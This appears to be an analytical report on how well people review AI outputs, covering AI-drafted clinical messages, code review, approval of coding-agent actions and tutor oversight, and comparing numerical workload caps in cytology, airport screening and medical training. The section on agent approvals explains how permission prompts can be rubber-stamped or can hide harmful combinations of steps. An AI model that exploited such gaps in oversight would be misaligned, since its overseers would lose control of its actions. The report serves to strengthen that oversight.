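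Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four AI-drafted messages. One misspelt a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave advice for a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 15 of the 20 doctors missed this error. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

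Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, depending on the error, sent the faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An employer who treated edits as proof of review would have counted those doctors as careful.

Even with a second reviewer, many errors would get through. If two doctors checked each draft independently and each missed two thirds of the errors, about 44% would reach the patient. The figure would be higher if doctors tend to miss the same errors.

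The experiment doesn't show how much of this the AI drafts caused, because it had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. A hurried doctor might mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft. Four errors are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply. Biro's team suggests that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound, but an average over 18 messages can't show whether attention fell during the session. With 22% of the drafts faulty, the doctors had far more errors to find than they would in most real inboxes. The prevalence effect is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but it could make everyday performance worse, since faulty drafts would be rarer.

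Clinicians have an additional safeguard because they can ignore the AI draft. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. In the live trials that measured use, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one trial, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. In another study in the review, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts were judged to pose a risk of severe harm or death.

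These figures come from different settings, but they give a rough idea of how much discarding drafts could matter. Suppose 700 of 10,000 drafts are dangerous and doctors miss two thirds of the dangerous ones they use. If they use every draft, about 470 dangerous replies go out. If they use a random 20%, about 93 do, and fewer if they tend to discard the bad ones. An employer who pushed doctors to use more drafts would weaken this safeguard even if they reviewed each draft just as carefully.

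Unused drafts still take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. In a trial that Hu and colleagues describe, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages.

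Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record* cites research in which people who reviewed notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the reviewers corrected about 88% of the notes that had such errors. This result may be better than Biro's partly because a doctor who has just dictated a note can check it against memory. Speech recognition also often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas Biro's draft about the stomach bug read well.

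In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from it removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. Some details that researchers count as omissions may therefore be ones that doctors don't think are worth recording.

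It is hard to tell from editing statistics how carefully doctors check AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The doctor with the lowest average may be careless or may be less concerned with style.

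### Reading on paper, computers and phones

Many more people have taken part in experiments comparing paper with screens than in experiments on AI drafts. *Don't throw away your printed books*, by Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, combined 54 studies with about 171,000 participants who read comparable texts on paper or on a screen. Readers understood the text slightly better on paper, by 0.21 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen paper reader would outscore a randomly chosen screen reader about 56% of the time.

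The advantage of paper over screens was larger when readers had limited time. In an earlier experiment that Delgado and colleagues describe, people who read on computers did worse than paper readers only under time pressure, and they were also more overconfident about what they had understood. This is worrying for sign-off, because a hurried reviewer who feels sure has little reason to reread. Studies that used only stories, which are less like the material reviewers usually check, found no advantage for paper.

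The gap is smaller for handheld devices. Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, in *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, found that comprehension was better on paper by 0.11 standard deviations when different groups read on each medium, and by 0.10 when the same people read on both. A randomly chosen paper reader would therefore outscore a randomly chosen handheld reader about 53% of the time. The review mainly covered tablets and e-readers, so it provides little evidence on phones.

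*Reading on a smartphone affects sigh generation, brain activity, and comprehension* reports that participants who read extracts from novels on a phone and on paper, with no time limit, scored lower on comprehension after reading on the phone. They did not read faster on the phone or hold it at a significantly different distance than the paper. One experiment with extracts from novels is a weak basis for a rule about clinical letters.

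*Don't Throw Away Your Notebook* attributes the disadvantage of screens mainly to shallower processing of the text, and less to luminance, contrast and tired eyes. If that is right, a better monitor won't eliminate the disadvantage.

Distraction seems to matter more than the device. *Distractions in digital reading* combined experiments in which something competed for the reader's attention. Distraction lowered comprehension by 0.61 standard deviations in studies with a time limit and 0.70 in those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Either effect is about three times as large as the gap between paper and screens. If a doctor approves letters on a phone while walking between wards, the walking may therefore reduce comprehension more than the phone does.

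These studies tested whether people could answer questions about a text, while a reviewer has to find what is wrong with it. Most also compared screens with paper, but the practical choice for employers is between a phone and a desktop computer. Salmerón and colleagues report that earlier reviews found no significant difference between computers and handheld devices, though those reviews included few studies of handheld devices. It is reasonable to expect at most a small loss from reading a short letter on a phone, if the reviewer has the same evidence and quiet as at a desktop. But the patient's record is much harder to consult on a small screen, and that could easily matter more.

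### Twice as many code changes, with no larger share reverted

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, also increased, but more slowly than pull requests overall, so their share fell slightly.

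Human review became thinner over the same period.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

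The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Excluding changes that no person reviewed, each reviewer had on average about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. If the median size is a fair guide, that meant nearly three times as many lines. Reviewers who spent the same number of hours reviewing would have had little more than a third as much time per line. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so almost all of the extra reviews were approvals without comments.

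Reverts capture only some faults, so they can't show that the lost human review was useless. A revert happens when somebody notices a problem, usually fairly soon, and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. If an engineer repairs the fault with a new change, or if a security hole goes unnoticed for two years, there is no revert. He et al. also warn that reverts miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

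In the study, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The share of pull requests devoted to fixing bugs therefore rose by an estimated 44%. This gives some reason for concern because developers may have been repairing new bugs, though they may instead have been clearing a backlog of old ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't see whether the fixes affected the same files.

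Even a perfect count of faults after release would not measure how well people reviewed the code, because the count also depends on how many faults there were before review. If 4% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, 1.6% of changes get through with faults. The result is the same if better AI halves the faulty share to 2% while the catch rate falls to 20%. A stable revert rate is consistent with both cases, and also with automated reviewers catching faults that people no longer look for. If the volume of changes triples, a stable rate still means about three times as many faults in the product.

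Other companies show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that held steady from early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. A general shortage of time seems a more likely cause than reviewers having less to criticise, because comments fell on both kinds of change.

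Large changes should make this shortage worse. A reviewer with 30 minutes can spend 30 seconds on each line of a 60-line change but only three seconds on each line of a 600-line change. The order of the files might matter too. If reviewers work down the list and stop when time runs out, they are less likely to find a bug in the last file than the same bug in the first. Researchers could test this by planting the same bug at the top of the list for half of the reviewers and at the bottom for the rest, in changes of several sizes.

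AI now also influences where reviewers look. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved attention. This is a sensible response to having too much to read, but it recreates the problem of the mammogram marks, because a bug in a file the AI ranks as unimportant may get almost no human attention.

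### Approving an agent's actions

An agent that can run commands, delete files or send messages may do harm before anyone sees a finished product. Coding agents therefore often stop before certain steps and ask the user for permission. The user sees a short request, perhaps to install a package or run a script, and allows or refuses it.

A high approval rate shows very little about how carefully users check these requests, as with the police officers who followed VioGén's recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week and two are harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses only the two harmful ones approves 99%, while a user who allows everything unread approves 100%.

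The request may also leave out what the user most needs to know. For example, it may name a script without showing what the script does. Steps that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination, as when an agent reads a file of passwords and later sends data to an outside website. To catch that, the user needs the log of earlier actions as well as the latest request.

Checking an agent's actions is harder on a phone. Someone away from their desk might get a notification that the agent is waiting, read one or two lines and tap to allow the step. They can't easily open the script, compare files or run a test, and the agent sits idle while they look. Radiology accepts mobile devices for urgent decisions and advises a second look later on proper equipment, and a similar approach would work fairly well for agents. A company could allow phone approval for steps that are easy to undo and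 hold the rest until somebody is at a computer, since a later look is of little use for a step such as deleting the only copy of a database.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between approving each step and supervising from outside. In this view, a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and a gate that people pass through by routine "supplies no oversight at all". One alternative is to set limits beforehand, such as letting an agent read a project's files but not use the network.

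Setting limits beforehand might also reduce the prevalence effect. If a rule automatically allowed 180 of the 198 harmless requests in the example, the user would see only 20 requests, two of them harmful, which raises the harmful share from 1% to 10%. The gain depends on the rule never allowing a harmful request. Faas and colleagues point out that nobody has yet studied this form of oversight empirically.

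People who run many agents at once have even less attention for each. In *Comprehension Audits*, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell below 30% for "fleet operators", who are presumably people in this position. The share for this category was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were common, so agents explain at most part of the low figure.

### What a better interface did for tutors

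A reviewer who is bored or sees no point in the work may stop checking carefully. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. Students saw the assistant's responses before the tutors reviewed them.

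The tutors found the load manageable but the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also couldn't tell whether their comments affected the assistant. After about two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments once to revise the assistant's instructions.

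The filter and the sharing page were the most successful changes. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing odd or interesting ones gave them some sense of community. Most said in questionnaires that they felt more competent at the task. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. An interface can show the effect of a reviewer's work only after someone acts on it.

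The tutors also couldn't learn from the interface what counted as an error. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the company responsible has to set that standard, and that no interface can. Measuring review also requires such a standard, since nobody can calculate a catch rate without first agreeing on which outputs are faulty.

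The study is best read as a description of the problems, because it had eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and it introduced several changes at once. It did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found. The popular filter might even have reduced that number, because tutors who choose the most interesting conversations may miss mistakes in dull ones. A safer design would let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the others at random.

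Earlier workshops by some of the same researchers suggest that lack of time can also make review feel pointless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for answers near the borderline between grades or for mistakes the system seemed likely to make. Such targeted checking is probably a better use of 20 minutes, but it misses errors that reviewers don't expect.

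### Which findings carry over, and the missing experiment

The radiology findings differ a good deal in how well they apply to this work.

| Finding from radiology | Does it apply to text, code and agents? | Test that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Bright rooms hide faint detail | Hardly at all | None needed |
| Small screens show too little at once | Probably, when the source and the output compete for space | The same faults with the source visible or behind a link |
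| Halving reading time increases misses | Probably, but the size of the effect is unknown | Planted faults at several randomly assigned speeds |
| Long days and night work increase errors | Plausibly, since they affect the reader | The same drafts early and late in a shift |
| People miss more faults when faults are rare | Probably for agent requests, less clearly for clinical notes, where omissions are common | The same faults among few or many sound outputs |
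| Wrong AI answers sway experts | Very likely | Biro's experiment with an added group that writes without drafts |

A rule for sign-off on text or code could therefore leave out lighting and require that the reviewer can see the source, the full change or the action log. This requirement is easy to check and easy to meet on a desktop computer. Reasoning about the task supports it more than data on how many errors reviewers catch. For example, a doctor can't notice that a letter contradicts the patient's record without knowing what is in the record.

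Numerical limits are harder to transfer. The harm from rushing probably carries over from CT scans, but the number of minutes doesn't.

The most useful experiment still to be done would compare how well doctors catch planted errors in drafts on a phone and on a computer at a desk. Each doctor would see each error only once, and the researchers would vary which device it appeared on from doctor to doctor. To separate the effect of the device from the effect of having the evidence in view, half of the drafts on each device would appear on the same screen as the relevant part of the patient's record, and the other half would link to it. Everyone would work in a quiet room, so that the distractions of using a phone in a corridor would not be mistaken for an effect of the phone itself. The researchers would count both missed errors and false alarms.

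If doctors caught 35% of errors at a desk, close to what Biro found, and 25% on a phone, a study would need about 330 reviews of faulty drafts on each device to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Roughly 80 doctors could do this if each reviewed four drafts with planted errors on each device. If one draft in ten were faulty, each doctor would review 80 drafts in total. The Stanford clinicians spent about four and a half minutes on each message, and at that pace the study would take six hours per doctor and about 490 hours overall. Testing whether seeing the record helps more on one device than on the other would take several times as many reviews.

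## Numerical limits on human review in cytology, airport security and medical training

Legal limits on how much one person may review are rare, but a few jobs have had them long enough to show how they work in practice. The closest parallel to AI review is the screening of Pap tests in the United States, where since 2003 a machine has often chosen which parts of a slide the human reviewer examines. Regulators have had to work out how much effort reviewing a slide still takes.

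### A cap of 100 slides a day

In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, then searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or may become so. Laboratories routinely recheck only about a tenth of the slides that screeners pass as normal, so most misses go undetected at least until the woman's next test.

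In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that several women had been harmed because laboratories had wrongly passed their slides. Workloads at some of these laboratories reached about 200 slides a day or more, all examined by hand, according to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012). In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls that some screeners had quotas of that size or were paid per case.

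Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), under which regulators limited each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. A screener who reads 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, compared with 2.4 minutes at 200 slides a day.

Birdsong says that regulators had no robust data for the daily slide limit, "but clearly a limit was needed". *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) describes it as expert consensus. The limit may well be too high, since accuracy on some slides screened by hand seems to start falling at as few as 30 a day.

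Gagnon (2012) explains in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* that, within this cap, each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for every screener, based on that person's performance, and reassess it every six months. The limit is lower for shorter working hours, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. Slides examined for different employers count toward the same limit. In an FDA example, a screener who examines 40 slides in one laboratory and the equivalent of 47.5 in another has a daily total of 87.5.

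The FDA warns that laboratories should never treat the maximum as an expected output or a performance target. Hologic (2021), which makes one of the machines, repeats the warning in its product label. But many supervisors seem to have treated the maximum as the normal limit for everyone. In 2010 the FDA said supervisors were not setting personal limits as the law requires. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that 95–99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. Screeners' performance surely varies more than that, so laboratories mostly neglected the part of the rule that depended on measuring it.

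### Counting slides that a machine has already searched

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, scans each slide and selects the 22 small areas, or fields of view, that look most suspicious. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in these fields, the slide can pass as negative. Otherwise the screener must examine the whole slide. The FocalPoint GS, a rival machine that followed in 2008, selects ten fields. The original labels allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint.

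Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explains that the FDA set its daily limit by multiplying a high hourly rate from the trials by eight, without allowing for breaks. Nobody in the trials had screened that many slides in a day. The fastest ThinPrep screener's average of 230 slides a day was extrapolated from about 120 slides examined in 4.2 hours, according to Elsheikh (2012), a pathologist who chaired a task force on screening workloads. Faison defends the method as a way to find an upper limit, not an everyday pace. But an upper limit is meant to apply on the busiest days, when tiredness matters most, and doubling a half-day's count does not account for it.

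The labels also counted every slide once, whether the screener looked only at the machine's fields or went on to the whole slide. This worked only in laboratories that needed full reviews about as rarely as the trial, where 22% of ThinPrep slides needed one. If a laboratory fully reviewed half of its 200 slides, those 100 would reach the legal limit, and its screeners would still have to check the machine's fields on the other 100.

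In 2010 the FDA and the agency that inspects laboratories, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, settled on a new formula:

workload = 0.5 × (slides with machine-selected fields only) + 1 × (slides with a full review only) + 1.5 × (slides with both) ≤ 100

Suppose a screener checks only the selected fields on 100 slides, and checks the selected fields and then the whole slide on another 30. The first 100 slides count as half a unit each and the other 30 as one and a half, for a total of 95 units. The screener has examined 130 slides and can check the selected fields on ten more before reaching the 100-unit limit.

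Faison shows where the weights came from. If 100 full reviews fill an eight-hour day, each takes 4.8 minutes. In a day of 200 ThinPrep slides with 22% full reviews, the 44 full reviews take about 211 minutes. That leaves 269 minutes to review the fields on all 200 slides, about 1.35 minutes per slide. If a full review counts as 1, reviewing the fields alone counts as about 0.28, and reviewing the fields plus a full review counts as about 1.28. The FDA rounded these up to 0.5 and 1.5, which Faison calls a "simpler and safer" approach.

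If a screener fully reviews a share *r* of slides after seeing the selected fields, the new limit is

maximum slides per day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + r)

At the trial's full-review rate of 22%, the maximum fell from 200 slides to 139. It is 100 for a screener who fully reviews half of the slides, and still 200 for one who never does a full review.

The weights are based on a figure of 4.8 minutes, which came from the cap rather than from observing screeners. Regulators chose the cap without robust data when screening was manual, and it was later applied to screening with a machine. Government researchers have since timed 102 screeners, and Gutierrez reports that the median time for a full review was close to what the cap implies. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long people take, but the timings do not show how fast they can screen without missing cancers.

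The formula also gives a hurried laboratory an incentive to send fewer slides for full review. A full review adds a whole unit to the screener's count, as much as two more slides checked only in selected fields, so a screener close to the limit can get through more slides by finding fewer of them suspicious. Bredt mentions a related complaint, that the formula penalises screeners for finding abnormalities. Counting the full review for less would weaken the incentive, but it would also let screeners do more work in a day.

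### Accuracy above 100 machine-assisted slides

*The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System* (Wilbur, Black-Schaffer and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in a trial of 12,313 slides, machine assistance raised the detection of high-grade abnormalities by 19.6%, with slightly more false alarms. This gain may not hold when reviewers work faster.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System*, asked three screeners in Indianapolis to speed up over eight weeks. The screeners began at their usual pace, then worked as fast as they felt was safe, and finally tried to work about 15% faster than that. Other screeners rechecked every slide. Levi and colleagues used the same design with three other screeners and the FocalPoint machine, and Elsheikh's paper reports their results.

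| Measure | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest phase | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides reviewed in full | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% (as published) | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Units under the 2010 formula | About 66 | About 83 | About 67 | About 79 |

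The units in the last row are calculated from the rows above. By that count, all of these days would have been legal, but accuracy seems to have fallen well before the screeners reached 100 units.

The evidence for that fall is weaker than the published conclusions suggest. The ThinPrep study's figure of 8.3% doesn't match the paper's own counts. One table gives 300 abnormal results among 3,107 slides, which is 9.7%, while the three screeners' results add up to 267, or 8.6%. The drop from 10.4% is probably real if the lower count is right, but it could easily be chance if the higher one is.

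The share of abnormal slides that screeners missed rose from 3.8% (11 slides) to 7.0% (21 slides), which could also be due to chance. Elsheikh and colleagues argue that a recheck finds only about 30% of misses, so the true numbers were probably about three times as high. That correction is sensible, but they then tripled the counts and called the difference highly significant. Tripling the counts adds no evidence of a difference, because the estimate still rests on the 11 and 21 misses that were found.

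Other details make it more likely that the effect is real. At the faster pace, screeners reported fewer borderline results, and 59% of the women with these results had human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, compared with 48% at the slower pace. This suggests that the screeners were dismissing weaker signs, much like the radiologists who become more reluctant to recall women. In the FocalPoint study, abnormal results fell more, and the share of abnormal slides that screeners missed had risen to 6.9% by the fastest phase.

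In interviews afterwards, the ThinPrep screeners said they had ignored subtle clues that would normally have led them to review the whole slide. Two used a timer to keep up their pace. They sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The researchers had told them that the higher numbers were expectations, not quotas, but the screeners set themselves quotas anyway.

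Each study had only three screeners, and the fastest phase always came last. The screeners in Indianapolis also knew that colleagues would recheck all their slides, which may have made them less careful. These are serious weaknesses in the evidence for an exact threshold.

In 2011 Elsheikh's task force, set up by the American Society of Cytopathology, recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 units a day. This is just above the usual pace in both studies and below the fastest. The task force also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day, with compulsory breaks, and a full review of at least 15% of slides or twice the rate of abnormal results, whichever was higher. The review minimum would stop screeners from meeting the workload limit by skipping full reviews. It may also lead to pointless reviews, because a screener short of the quota can pick easy slides.

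The main professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but Elsheikh (2015) still argued that the federal maximum of 100 units was too high. He had earlier calculated that at 200 slides a day, handling each slide and entering its data would take about 91 seconds, leaving 53 seconds to look at 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

A laboratory that cut its average from 100 units to 70 would need about 43% more screener time for the same slides. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since many laboratories already worked below the cap. In a survey that Elsheikh cites, every hospital laboratory averaged no more than 100 machine-assisted slides per screener a day, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. But the survey covered only about 5% of American screeners, and most large commercial laboratories did not take part.

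### Inspectors with calculators

If inspectors find that a screener exceeded the slide cap on a particular day, the laboratory must rescreen all of that day's slides and prove that it has done so before it can pass the inspection. The same rule applies if a supervisor has lowered a screener's personal limit to 80 slides and the screener exceeds it.

Laboratories are apparently poor at noticing breaches themselves. Bredt told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch a screener who had examined too many slides. Staff checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but did not lower the limit for short days. Bredt found the breaches with a calculator, which surprised everyone. Some of these laboratories were pushing for output, while others had few slides and bad record forms. Software could do this arithmetic today, and an AI review tool that logs each approval could stop assigning cases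 to a reviewer who reaches the limit.

The cap's effect on missed cancers is harder to establish. Moriarty considers it one of the main reasons Pap screening has improved since 1988, and far more useful than the competence tests screeners also have to take. This is the informed opinion of someone who saw the old system, and halving a workload of 200 very plausibly helped. But laboratories also began to review old slides from women later found to have high-grade abnormalities, adopted better ways of preparing slides and added tests for HPV. Nobody assigned the cap at random, so its own contribution is unknown.

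#### New York's plan to raise its cap

States may set stricter limits. California had a cap of 80 slides a day when Paxton wrote, and New York has the same cap. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed giving up the state's stricter limit by raising the maximum for Pap and other gynaecological slides from 80 to 100 a day. A screener would have to spend at least eight hours examining slides to reach 100, and laboratories would still have to lower the maximum for shorter days. For someone who examines slides for seven hours, the maximum would rise from 70 to 87.

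Under the present rules, a laboratory director can approve up to 96 slides for an individual screener with a good record of accuracy, and must notify the state. The proposal would delete this provision and let screeners go above 80 without special approval, though personal limits and six-monthly assessments would remain. If New York's laboratories set personal limits as Bredt described, most screeners will move to the new maximum of 100. The change also goes in the opposite direction from the professional societies' advice, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the societies' 70 is an average for a laboratory and 100 is a maximum for one person.

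### Twenty minutes of x-ray images

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long staff at European airports may screen x-ray images of cabin baggage without a break. Screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop for at least ten minutes, during which they may do other work, such as searching bags by hand. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

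The limit on how long airport screeners work without a break probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance such as Mackworth's. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, could trace it only to a conversation with an airport security expert. In 2015, American screeners worked for 30 minutes at a time.

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested the 20-minute limit on 71 professional screeners. One group looked at x-ray images of bags for an hour without a break, while the other took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Each screener did the test twice, once with a weapon or bomb in an eighth of the images and once with one in half of them.

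Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones over the hour, and the breaks made no measurable difference to accuracy. Screeners who had no breaks reported more distress. When threats were rarer, both groups raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes, which looks like the prevalence effect developing as they learned how rare threats were.

One bag in eight still contained a bomb, far more often than in real screening, and nobody was in danger if a screener missed it. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) addressed these problems with a field study that followed 41 screeners at an international airport for four months. It measured how well they detected fictional weapons that software added to images of real bags. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked, while the other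 19 kept to about 20 minutes.

The two groups detected almost the same share of the fictional weapons, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. In long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners worked through many images per minute. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled.

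In twenty minutes, a screener can see 60 bags on a slow morning or 120 in a rush. The European rule treats these workloads the same unless the flow of bags stops, although pace seems to matter more than time spent. A limit that shortened as the number of images per minute rose would fit the evidence better, but it would be harder for supervisors to apply.

Buser and colleagues suggest that sessions of 30–40 minutes would be feasible if other airports get similar results. That is reasonable for quiet rooms away from the checkpoint, where they did their study and where walking back and forth every 20 minutes wastes time. It is less convincing for airports with fixed sessions, because the screeners in the study could stop when they felt tired, and even the long sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The study also found that differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation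 in detection as session time, workload, time of day and the passing months combined. This supports setting a limit for each screener rather than one limit for everyone.

The 20-minute limit has remained despite this evidence. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), changed how screeners qualify but did not change the limit.

### The 80-hour week for trainee doctors

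Limits on trainee doctors' hours in the United States also began with a scandal. After the death of a young patient, Libby Zion, and the malpractice case that followed, New York set up a commission under the physician Bertrand Bell. In 1989 the state limited trainees to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and barred them from being on call more often than every third night. The national body that accredits training programmes adopted its own limits in July 2003.

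Bell wrote in 2007 that he had developed the 80-hour rule "on my porch" by "informal reasoning". Much research had already linked lost sleep to poorer thinking, but almost none of it supported a limit of 80 hours over one of 70 or 90. The limit applies to average weekly hours, so a trainee may work 100 hours in one week if another week has only 60.

Shorter hours gave trainees better sleep, less fatigue and a better quality of life, but a meta-analysis found no uniform benefit to patient safety. One possible reason is that limiting hours creates more handovers to doctors who know less about the patients, and any mistakes this causes offset some of the benefit of rest. Critics also worry that trainees see fewer cases and become less capable specialists.

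Tiredness doesn't affect all tasks equally. In one experiment, trainees in trauma surgery performed simulated surgical tasks about as well after a 24-hour shift as before it, although physiological measures showed that they were tired. The experiment did not test the kind of analysis needed to read a scan. A weekly limit on hours also doesn't control what time of day people work. The Mayo Clinic fellows who made more errors at night were working well within the duty-hour rules.

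A finding of no clear benefit is also ambiguous. Trainees generally report their own hours and depend on the programme that would be penalised for a breach, so some may under-report. If true hours fell by less than official hours, the studies are better evidence about the effect of the rule than about the effect of more rest.

### How the limits compare

| | Pap slides, United States | Cabin baggage, EU | Trainee doctors, United States |
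|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 slides in 24 hours | 20 minutes of images, then 10 without | 80 hours a week on average |
| Origin of the number | Expert opinion | Probably laboratory research on vigilance | One physician's informal reasoning |
| How to check it | Slide counts and hours worked | Log-in times | Mostly trainees' own reports |
| Effect on errors | Probably fewer, but nobody has isolated the effect | Unclear, since longer sessions did about as well except at a high pace | No uniform benefit |
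| When technology changed | The limit doubled, and the counting method was corrected after seven years | Software may now clear some images, and the 20 minutes stayed | The limit ignores how much work fits into an hour |

The slide cap is the limit most likely to have reduced errors, and the only one that controls the time available for each case. A screener working at the cap has 4.8 minutes per slide, however the employer arranges the day. An hours limit doesn't protect the time per case, because a hospital can give a rested doctor more patients per hour. The limit may even encourage this if the hospital cuts hours without hiring anyone.

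A limit based on counting cases has to be revised whenever the nature of a case changes. The new counting formula came seven years after the first machine was approved, and screeners could have been working to the wrong limit throughout that time. Another revision may soon be due. A comparison led by Kathleen Murphy found that screeners needed 70 seconds per slide with a newer digital system and 138 with ThinPrep, and agreed about equally well with the final diagnosis. The present weight of 0.5 corresponds to 144 seconds per slide. If regulators set the weight by time alone, it would fall to about 0.24 and allow more than 400 slides a day. No one should accept that limit without first testing screeners over full days at that pace.

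Gutierrez proposed in 2016 that each screener have personal weights, which the machine would update from that person's performance over the previous few weeks. This would allow for real differences in speed. But weights based on time would also reward haste, because someone who rushed for a month would earn a higher limit for the next. The proposal might have kept the weights within a fixed range, which would limit the problem without removing it. To avoid rewarding haste, the weights would need to depend on accuracy as well.

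Birdsong raises another problem that no counting formula accounts for. HPV vaccination makes disease rarer, so the prevalence effect could make reviewing the same number of slides less safe, even with the same machine and screener.

### Whether a rough cap is better than none

A rough cap is easiest to justify when current practice is extreme, as it was at Cigna. US regulators didn't need to know whether 80 or 100 slides was the best limit to conclude that screening 200 by hand was too many. Waiting for good data could have taken more than two decades, since the best experiments on workload still had only three screeners each 20 years after the 1987 reports.

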